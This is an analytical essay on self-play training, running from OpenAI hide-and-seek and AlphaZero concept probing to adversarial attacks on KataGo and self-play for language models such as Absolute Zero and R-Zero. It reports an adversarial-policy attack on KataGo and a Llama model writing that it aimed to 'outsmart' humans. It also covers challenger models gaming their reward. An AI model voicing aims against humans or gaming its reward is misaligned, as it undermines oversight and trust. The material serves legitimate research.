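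The remaining option is to watch the agents play. That works for a small arena with six strategies, but the researchers warn that it will become intractable in larger, more open-ended worlds. Even in the small arena, people could watch only a tiny sample of the games, because the default run played about 1,080 a second.

### Five transfer tests

Baker and colleagues proposed measuring skills directly, by giving trained agents new tasks in the same simulator. Such tests also bear on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson, because they show whether what an agent learns in one game is of use elsewhere. The researchers devised five:

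- **Object counting:** The agent watches six boxes disappear behind walls to the left or right and has to say how many went each way.
- **Lock and return:** The agent searches six rooms for a box, locks it, and goes back to where it started.
- **Sequential lock:** The agent has to lock four boxes in an order it can discover only by trying, using ramps to get from room to room.
- **Construction from blueprint:** The agent places boxes on one to four marked sites.
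- **Shelter construction:** The agent builds a shelter around a cylinder.

In the counting test, the researchers froze the network and trained only a small probe-like addition that read the answer from its memory. In the other four tests, the agents continued to learn. The researchers compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from random weights and with agents previously trained on curiosity alone. The curiosity-trained agents received a reward of 0.1/√N for reaching a situation for the Nth time, so the first visit earned ten times as much as the hundredth visit.

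The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both comparison groups at lock and return, sequential lock, and construction from blueprint. At counting, they did slightly worse than the curious agents. At shelter construction, they learned a little more slowly than agents that started from random weights and ended up no better.

This last result is surprising because the agents had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games. OpenAI concluded that they had the skill but needed a lot more practice to use it in another context. The researchers suspect that the network stores its skills in an entangled form, so training cannot easily separate building from the rest of hide-and-seek. The test may also account for part of the result. Before each task, the researchers reset the network's last layer, so every agent had to relearn how to turn its internal state into actions.

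The researchers also tested agents from each of the six stages. On the lock-and-return task, agents from each later stage did better, and those from the last did 20% better than those from the first. Scores on the two building tasks had little to do with the stage. Agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as those that had been building forts for most of their training.

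Agents from the first stage were extremely good at counting, better than all the comparison agents, but those from later stages had lost the ability. This may be because keeping track of things out of sight is useful in a chase but less so once the hiders sit in a fort. The reward would not have revealed the loss, because the game no longer depended on the skill.

The agents adapted better to changes within hide-and-seek. The hiders' reward fell only gradually in games with four to six hiders or up to four ramps, more than they had met in training. Outside researchers still expressed doubts to Quanta Magazine. Wojciech Jaśkowski of the Swiss company Nnaisense saw no groundbreaking methods in the work after Dota 2 and StarCraft. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such training adapts agents to one niche or enables them to solve problems they have never met. The agents'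 poor results on the five tests of new tasks suggest that it mostly adapted them to one niche.

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a pretrained AI model that had learned about objects and tools from web data in a similar game. One hider and one seeker took turns, saw the arena only as video images, and acted by writing short programs. After every round of five games, each side reviewed its mistakes and wrote down lessons for the next round. The hider was building shelters by the fourth round (within 20 games), and the seeker was using a ramp by the tenth (within 50 games).

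The 2019 agents needed about 25 million and 100 million games for the same two steps. Chi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not measure how efficiently the agents learn, since the 2019 agents started from random weights and the 2026 agents only had to work out how to apply what they knew. People have also written at length about forts and ramps, but not about box surfing, which is not among the 2026 agents' milestones.

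## What later tests found that training records had missed

The developers of these systems tracked training mostly through ratings, win rates and a few statistics they had chosen in advance. Researchers who later examined AlphaZero's network found many chess concepts that people use, along with some that were new to grandmasters. Other researchers trained an opponent that won over 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo, even though a novice can beat that opponent. KataGo's rising ratings had not revealed this weakness.

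### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network at successive stages of training. They trained it for a million steps, somewhat longer than the original run, and saved copies along the way. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

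At each of its 20 layers, the network turns a chess position into 16,384 numbers, z. A probe tries to calculate a concept from these numbers, such as how much more freely one side's pieces can move than the other's. Its answer is a weighted sum, w·z + b, and training looks for the weights that minimize

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ × (Σ|w| + |b|)

where c is the true value of the concept and λ is a small constant. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero. This keeps the probe simple, because a complicated one might learn the concept by itself instead of finding it in the network.

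The researchers scored each probe on new positions. For concepts with a range of values they used r², the fraction of squared error that the probe removes compared with always guessing the average. The concepts were the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation and 116 others that the team programmed. They used the same positions from human games for every saved network, so any change in a score between two networks had to come from the networks.

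The team also tested which concepts went along with the network's own estimate of who would win. Together the measurements give this timetable:

| Training steps | Change |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The value of the pieces begins to predict the network's estimate |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopts standard openings |
| From about 32,000 | Probes for many concepts improve quickly; king safety, threats and mobility begin to predict the estimate |
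| 64,000 | From the tenth layer on, probes read Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 |
| 128,000 | The weights of the pieces approach their conventional values, and the probe for Stockfish's score levels off |

The period of rapid change was short. White's most common first move, the king's pawn to e4, went from one of 20 roughly equal options to a standard choice within 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of Black's four usual replies rose from about 20% to 80%. At the original chess run's pace of 700,000 steps in nine hours, those 35,000 steps would take less than half an hour. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

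Before seeing the measurements, Kramnik studied games between networks from different stages of training. He thought the network at 16,000 steps lost because it misjudged the value of pieces in complex positions, while the one at 64,000 beat the one at 32,000 mainly because it understood king safety better. The measurements had shown these skills developing in roughly the same order. In games from sharp openings, the network at 64,000 steps was about 365 Elo points stronger than the one at 32,000.

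The probes' errors could also be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 cases where the probe was too favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for such a capture because its search will find it, while AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for it before any search.

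### A different order from human history

Like human beginners, AlphaZero learned the value of the pieces first, but its openings developed in the opposite direction from those of human players. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves in bits, as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each move. Twenty equally likely moves give 4.32 bits, and one move played every time gives 0.

AlphaZero began at 4.32 bits and ended between 2.76 and 3.02 in three runs, as it discarded bad moves. Recorded human games from before 1800 come to only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began with the pawn to e4. By the end of the 20th century, top-level play had reached 1.87 bits. People started with one good move and slowly found others, while AlphaZero started with all of them and narrowed them down. (There are only 135 recorded games from before 1800, so the early human figure is rough.)

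AlphaZero's path also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs came to prefer the traditional reply, a pawn move, and the other two the Berlin defense. Human players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik made it popular at the top level, but AlphaZero took it up soon after learning the basics. The order in which people learned chess therefore seems to come partly from the game and partly from the players.

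### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

These probes could find only concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for others by starting from AlphaZero's own decisions:

1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search had chosen with lines it had rejected. They looked for a direction v in the network's internal state such that v·z was at least as high for the chosen line as for the rejected ones at every move. Among the possible directions, they took the one with the smallest Σ|v|. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison.
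3. They found positions that exemplified each candidate concept and trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them. They kept the concept only if this student then chose AlphaZero's move more often in the others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce v more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

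Fewer than 2% of the candidates remained. Schut and colleagues had other evidence that AlphaZero's games contained something new. They compared 17,184 positions from its games with the same number from human games. As board positions, the two sets were about equally varied, spanning 728 and 730 independent directions. In a late layer of the network, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 directions and the human positions spanned 7,857.

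Four of the world's best players took part in the final test: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers published the scores without names.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
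| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it. All four grandmasters improved, but a single puzzle changes a player's score by 6 to 8 percentage points. No comparison group of grandmasters studied unrelated positions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The test of the student network did include such a comparison, and the network learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

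In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the same square. In one line of AlphaZero's analysis, the weakness later let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterward.

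Players did not learn another concept, playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a later puzzle because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a more familiar one.

### What a probe cannot show

As with OpenAI Five, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. McGrath and colleagues point out that the probe may have found something that only tends to occur with the concept. Schut and colleagues tested whether the network uses a concept by shifting its internal state slightly toward that concept. The network then solved more puzzles on that theme, which is better evidence of use than a good probe score.

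In well-trained networks, probes for threats and material balance worked best in early layers and much worse in later ones. The network may use this information in further calculations and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe can't read. Someone who examined only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the network had never computed it.

The bigger limitation is that researchers have to decide what to look for. Schut and colleagues didn't need to name a concept in advance, but they looked only at positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. If both versions make the same mistake, the position never enters the sample. KataGo's most serious weakness was probably a shared mistake of this kind, since unrelated Go programs also had it.

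### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

An attack on KataGo needs a different kind of training from self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the researchers trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data. They also changed the tree search. In normal self-play, the search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program itself would. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves.

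The adversary began with random weights and at first would have lost every game to a fully trained opponent, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo without search. They then moved on to later versions and finally gave KataGo more and more search. They could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights.

The researchers' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After only 20.4 GPU-days of training, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while that could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

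The researchers repeated the attack against the protected program. This took about 2,220 GPU-days, or 14% of the computing used to train this version of KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's own, then surrounding the ring from outside and capturing it. A human player would see the danger and respond. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before it loses the ring, often until one move before.

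| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

More search helped, but not enough to make KataGo safe. It is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 simulations per move, and running 10 million takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two rows are based on 50 games each.

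The adversary is bad at Go in general. According to *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, team member Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. So a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, but this result is a counterexample.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

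The trained adversary did much worse against other programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It had learned to predict KataGo's moves, and these programs played differently. But people who understood the idea adapted it and used circular groups to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other strong programs, so the weakness was not specific to KataGo.

AlphaZero's design was vulnerable too. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero playing Go. The attacker won 90% of games when the replica used no search and 65% when it used 800 simulations per move.

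### Why the rating kept rising

KataGo's rating could rise because both sides in self-play had the same weakness. If both players think a ring is safe, its owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it. The ring usually survives, and the result seems to confirm the network's estimate. Search doesn't easily correct the error, because the network directs it toward other moves unless the capture is close enough for the search to reach. Robinson's guarantee for fictitious play didn't help, because none of KataGo's opponents in self-play found the winning reply.

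A new version of KataGo that beats the previous one in 64% of games leads it by 100 Elo points. If one game in 10,000 involved an endangered ring and the new version lost every one of those games, its win rate would fall to 63.99% and its lead would shrink by about 0.05 points. No rating based on a few hundred games could detect this. An adversary that produces a ring in nearly every game wins 97.3% of the time, which would put it about 620 points above KataGo.

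KataGo evidently kept this weakness for at least the last three quarters of its training, even as it improved. The adversary trained against the final network also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training. It did poorly against a much earlier version, and an attack developed against that early version did not work well on later ones, so KataGo seems to have lost some other weaknesses during training.

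Researchers examined the effects of a ring of stones inside KataGo only after a series of defeats had shown them where to look. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a gap. The network's internal states were similar up to layer 25, but a few groups of values differed sharply at layer 26, which helped locate the weakness. Later training against the attack changed the same groups.

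### Three attempts at a defense

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. It lost all 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023 that used 32 simulations per move. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move.

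Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later networks and tried two others. One, similar in purpose to AlphaStar's exploiters, alternated between training the defender and training the attacker over nine rounds. The researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo.

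The other was a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network processes the board in small neighborhoods, and its developer had suggested that it might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, which then fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the program they trained with a vision transformer reached the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

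All three defenses failed against new attacks:

| Defense | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, December 2023 network | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training from ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
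| The same | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, where several members of the team worked. In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

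The nine-round contest gave the most protection. Its final network beat all the earlier adversaries, and the separately trained adversary hardly ever won once the defender used 4,096 simulations. But at 512 simulations, a level that is already superhuman, that adversary won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the defender's compute. To a human player, the rings that KataGo could handle looked only slightly different from those it couldn't.

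The vision transformer's result makes KataGo's type of network an unlikely explanation for the weakness. The transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 simulations even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, though they can't rule out that a deeper transformer would do better.

The researchers suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, since KataGo needs fairly little computing to learn to stop any particular one. Finding attacks was the bottleneck in their contest and took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. They also suggest training a varied population of players. That may help, but in StarCraft, league exploiters stopped finding weaknesses while a nearly unbeatable attack still existed.

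*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes MADRID, a method that finds failures with less computation than training an attacker would take. It searches for varied situations in which a given agent makes mistakes, and it works with any type of agent. MADRID could supply some of the variety that the Go defenses lacked, but it is not evidence that anyone has repaired KataGo.

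The most recent network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026, but nobody seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against them. Their strength in ordinary games doesn't show whether they still have the weakness, since earlier networks also became stronger without losing it.

### Positions AlphaZero misjudged

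In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero on two collections of chess positions that confuse computers. The Penrose set has 53 positions, including fortresses, in which one side has more pieces but can't break through. The Challenge set consists of puzzles that need several correct moves in a row. The researchers used a version of AlphaZero with less training than the full one and gave it a million simulations per position.

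| Training | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 12% | 4% |
| Self-play that also starts from the puzzles | 76% | 96% |
| The same, with extra exploration and other changes | 94% | 100% |

The researchers never gave AlphaZero the solutions, but it could learn nearly all of them by playing from the positions, which ordinary self-play had never reached. When they trained it on part of the Penrose set, it solved 88% of the remaining positions, but its solve rate was only 12% when they trained it on a single Penrose position and tested it on another. Similarly, practice on known ring positions helped KataGo with close variations but not with less familiar ones.

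Zahavy and colleagues then tried to make the learner's experience more varied. They trained ten players within one network, which received the player's number as an extra input. One player trained only to win. The others also earned a reward for placing their pieces differently from the most similar player on the team. If d is the difference between two players' average piece placements and L is the desired difference, this reward is proportional to

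1 − (d/L)³

When the difference d is half the desired difference L, the factor is 0.875, so the players still gain by becoming more different. The factor is zero when d equals L and negative beyond that, which keeps the players from playing badly just to be different.

The team used the same amount of training as a single AlphaZero. In matches from 74 openings that gave one side an advantage, the player that trained only to win was about 30 Elo points stronger than the ordinary AlphaZero. Choosing a player for each opening, based on results from other games in that opening, increased the lead to 50 points. The best choices in hindsight would have increased it to 60.

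On puzzles, the team often contained a player with the right answer, but the program didn't always select that player. With full training and 100 million simulations, the team, choosing a player by its search results, solved about 9 percentage points more of one difficult set than the player trained only to win. It showed no clear gain on the Challenge and Penrose sets. Varied training made AlphaZero somewhat stronger and broader. The researchers did not train an adversary against the team, so its 50-point lead is little evidence of how exploitable it is.

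### How much such defeats matter

One objection is that these defeats are too rare, and take too much computing to find, to matter. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before the attack, and as far as the researchers behind the attack know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Finding it took over four times as much computing as the first KataGo run had needed to surpass ELF OpenGo. Many of the chess positions are puzzles that people composed to fool computers. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games will hardly ever get a wrong evaluation because of a ring of stones.

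But we can't predict how often an adversary will exploit a weakness from how often it appears in ordinary play, because the adversary needs to find it only once. Pelrine learned the ring attack by studying game records, and other players then used it against programs the researchers had no special access to. Later attacks on the improved networks also took only a small fraction of the compute used to train the defenders.

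The objection is more convincing for a program that searches extensively and faces opponents that can't practice against a copy of it. Search lowered the success rate of almost every attack, and the adversaries depended on querying the victim's network during training. Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable, as the KataGo researchers acknowledge. Still, Go has exact rules, a limited choice of moves and programs far above human level, which ought to make it one of the easier domains in which to build a reliable system.

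The time needed to fix weaknesses also matters when judging self-play as a precedent for fast progress. The first KataGo run surpassed ELF OpenGo in 19 days. Seventeen months after the developer began adding positions with rings to KataGo's training, a new adversary could still use a ring to beat it in more than half of their games.

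## Self-play training of language models

A Go program can train indefinitely through self-play because its opponent keeps producing new positions and the rules determine who won. A language model working on mathematics or programming has neither, so self-play requires a source of tasks and a verifier, which is a program that checks whether an answer is right.

By early 2025, developers commonly used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to teach language models to reason. People wrote or collected these problems. Several groups then had the model write its own problems, an idea that *LongZero* (2026) traces to AlphaGo Zero. The groups' methods differ mainly in how they check the answers.

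### How Absolute Zero makes and checks its tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model to do two jobs. As the proposer, it writes programming tasks, and as the solver, it tries to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one, so that an input of 6 gives 13. The solver can face three kinds of task:

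- **Deduction:** It sees the program and the 6, and has to predict the 13.
- **Abduction:** It sees the program and the 13, and has to find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** It sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer reads a few earlier tasks and writes a program and an input that differ from them. A computer then runs the program twice and rejects it if it crashes, uses forbidden software packages or gives different outputs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the task. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.

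The computer also checks the solver's answers. In abduction, it runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that gives the right output. In induction, the solver gets only half of the examples, and its program must also work on the other half, so a program that merely lists the answers the solver was given will fail.

The proposer doesn't have to be able to solve its own task, because a computer can easily run a short program even when the result is hard for the model to predict. Running the code in Python therefore determines whether an answer is correct, much as the rules of Go determine who won.

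The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

reward = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer earns 0.75 if the solver gets 2 of 8 attempts right, 0.125 if it gets 7 right, and nothing if it gets all or none right.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, although the formula pays most, 0.875, for a task solved only once in eight attempts. Very hard tasks are still a bad bet for the proposer, because the solver will usually fail all eight attempts. If its true chance of success is p, the proposer's average reward is

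(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This comes to 0.07 when p is 1%, 0.65 when p is 26%, and 0.50 when p is 50%. With eight attempts, the proposer's best tasks are those the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

Training compares each reward with the average for the same job and the same kind of task, then divides the difference by the standard deviation. If 90% of deduction answers and 10% of induction answers are right, a right answer is 0.33 standard deviations above average in deduction and 3 above in induction, so the model learns more from a right answer when right answers are rare.

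### What Absolute Zero gained

The main experiments used two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. One is a general model and the other, Coder, specializes in programming. The programming scores below are averages over three tests, and the mathematics scores are averages over six. The last column is the average of these two scores.

| Starting model | Further training | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
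|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| General | Open-Reasoner-Zero, with 57,000 collected math problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Coder | AceCoder, with 22,000 collected programming tasks | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The best Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher than Open-Reasoner-Zero, the strongest of the comparison models trained on collected problems. But it started from Coder, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general model. When Absolute Zero also started from the general model, it scored 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero. The results show that training on self-made tasks can compete with training on tens of thousands of collected ones, but not that it is better.

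Some of the tests are also small. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, Coder improved from 6.7% to 20%, or from 2 correct answers to 6.

The gain in mathematics is surprising because the training tasks were all about programs. Zhao and colleagues point out that models trained on collected programming tasks gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. However, most of those models started from a version that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, which scored 37.0 in mathematics and had less room to improve. The two that started from Coder gained about 4 points, still far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2. Absolute Zero's training also transferred much better than that of OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents.

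Alibaba's tuned version scored 46.7 overall, almost exactly what the general model reached with Absolute Zero. This suggests that part of the gain came from helping the model use abilities it already had. An untuned model may be able to solve a problem but fail to work through it patiently or state the answer clearly, and any training that rewards right answers is likely to help with that.

Larger models gained more. The Coder versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the other two kept improving. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when trained with a method that used collected problems.

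When the proposer was prompted for tasks but not trained, the general model's score fell from 46.8 to 45.4, so learning to choose tasks of the right difficulty accounted for only about a fifth of the 7-point gain. Variety mattered more, as the score fell to 43.8 when the proposer wasn't shown earlier tasks to differ from, and to 43.3 when the model trained on deduction alone.

### What the model already knew

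"Zero data" means that Absolute Zero used no outside tasks or answers in this stage of training. The model had already learned in pretraining to predict text, most of it written by people. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). AlphaZero's network, by contrast, began with random weights.

The researchers supplied only one example task, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have started without it. This was possible because the model had already learned to write Python from human code. People also chose the three kinds of task, wrote the instructions for both jobs and designed the reward.

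A task is useful for training only if the model already solves it occasionally. If the solver never succeeds, the proposer earns nothing under the reward formula and the solver has no right answer to learn from. Practice can make the model reliable at tasks it solved only occasionally, which may bring harder ones within reach, but this progress is not guaranteed to continue for long. AlphaZero, by contrast, could learn from its first game, because every game had a result under the rules.

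Zhao and colleagues raised a safety concern about alarming passages that the Llama model occasionally wrote while working on its tasks, which they call "uh-oh moments". In one, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The reward depended only on tasks and answers, so it did not directly encourage such statements. This was a weak model, and a model trained on a lot of human text can write such a sentence without having any such plan. But the researchers had not expected it, and they concluded that a system that makes its own tasks still needs oversight.

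### Majority votes in place of a verifier

Most questions are not about the output of a short program. R-Zero, another system from 2025, does not use an outside verifier. According to *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), it trains its proposer, called the challenger, and its solver in turn, keeping one fixed while the other trains. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct.

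*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the challenger's reward as

1 − 2 × |a − 1/2|

where a is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one. If 4 of 8 agree, the reward is 1. If 6 agree it is 0.5, and if all 8 agree it is 0. R-Zero thus rewards questions on which the solver is divided, whereas Absolute Zero rewards questions that the solver often gets wrong.

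Voting works if the right answer is already the most likely one. If the solver gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority of nine attempts will be right 73% of the time. Training on majority answers should therefore improve the solver. This is amplification in Christiano's sense, because many runs of a weak system produce a better decision than a single run.

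If R-Zero's solver is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer will be right only 27% of the time, and training will reinforce the mistakes. Python would catch these errors in Absolute Zero, but R-Zero has no such check. KataGo had a similar weakness with rings of stones: both sides in self-play misevaluated them in the same way, and the results seemed to confirm the error.

R-Zero reports that three rounds of training improved a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by about 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. Over those rounds, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63% as the questions became harder. R-Zero uses no collected questions, but it too depends on a pretrained model and on human-written instructions about what kind of question to write.

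### Verifiers from games and formal mathematics

*SPIRAL* (2025) goes back to real games, having a language model play itself at simple zero-sum text games such as tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and a form of poker with three cards. As in Go, the rules determine the winner and the opponent improves along with the player.

The purpose is to improve the model's general reasoning. Training on the poker game alone raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's results in mathematics and general reasoning by 8% to 9%. The developers attribute this to habits useful in both settings, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. As with Absolute Zero, the starting model was untuned, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer carefully. The human input consists of pretraining and the choice of games.

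The training needed a separate average reward for each role, since one side may have an advantage from the start. Without separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest to AlphaZero. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it learns to prove statements in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. The statement still to be proved corresponds to the board position, and a step in the proof corresponds to a move. A network guides the program's search for proofs and learns from the proofs the program finds.

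AlphaProof doesn't play an opponent, so the challenge has to come from the problems themselves, and it got most of those from people. According to a summary of the paper, also titled *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, a translation system based on Google's Gemini model turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million statements in Lean.

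Errors in these translations do less harm than R-Zero's wrong labels. A bad translation changes the problem, but usually still produces a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. If it finds a proof that Lean accepts, it learns from a correct proof, even if the statement differs from the original problem.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the first time AI had reached the level of a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof spent part of its time training on variations of the problem it was trying to solve. According to Nature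 Asia, the developers acknowledged difficulties with other kinds of advanced problems.

| System | Source of tasks | What checks the answers | Human input besides pretraining | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model itself | Python | Three kinds of task, instructions, one trivial program | 3 to 13 points; the smallest model leveled off after about 200 steps |
| R-Zero | A challenger model | The solver's own majority vote | Instructions | About 7 points over three rounds |
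| SPIRAL | A copy of the model as opponent | Rules of text games | Choice of games | 8% to 9% |
| AlphaProof | Translated human problems | Lean | About 1 million problems | Silver-medal level, together with AlphaGeometry 2 |

The gains were measured on different tests and from different starting models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. None of the first three gains resembles AlphaZero's rise from random play to superhuman chess in hours. But those three came from small models, so they are weak evidence about what a large company could achieve with the same loop.

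### Where the gains stop

Without outside guidance, self-play training often levels off quickly or even makes the model worse. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) attributes this to models reinforcing their own biases, drifting away from useful subjects and producing increasingly similar tasks.

The paper's remedy is to add a small set of questions and answers from people. The challenger sees a few of them whenever it writes new questions, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and self-made ones. Trained this way, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights scored 3 points higher in mathematics than it did with R-Zero, and about as well as a model trained on 20 times as much human data. The result is a reason to doubt that better self-play will soon make a little human data unnecessary. The human data kept the self-made questions on useful subjects and gave the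 solver labels that did not depend on its own vote.

Progress is also hard to measure from within the training loop. In the guided system, the challenger trains for 5 steps and the solver for the next 10. The solver's accuracy drops sharply each time the challenger supplies new questions, because they are harder. An accuracy of 60% in a late cycle may represent much more skill than 60% in an early one, or the same skill on questions with worse labels. Distinguishing these cases requires tests from outside the loop, like the matches against Stockfish that measured AlphaZero's progress.

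A challenger can also earn its reward in unhelpful ways. If one type of question divides the solver's votes, the challenger can keep asking variations of it. *Beyond Uncertainty* therefore calculates the challenger's reward as

α × uncertainty + β × disagreement − repetition

where α and β are constants. Uncertainty refers to divided votes, as in R-Zero, and the last term is a penalty for repetitive questions. To measure disagreement, the method has several variants of the solver answer the same question and compares their majority answers. Suppose there are four variants, each of them certain, but two answer 12 and two answer 15. Each variant's own votes are unanimous, yet at least two variants must be wrong. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that all the variants share, and models with the same pretraining are likely to share some.

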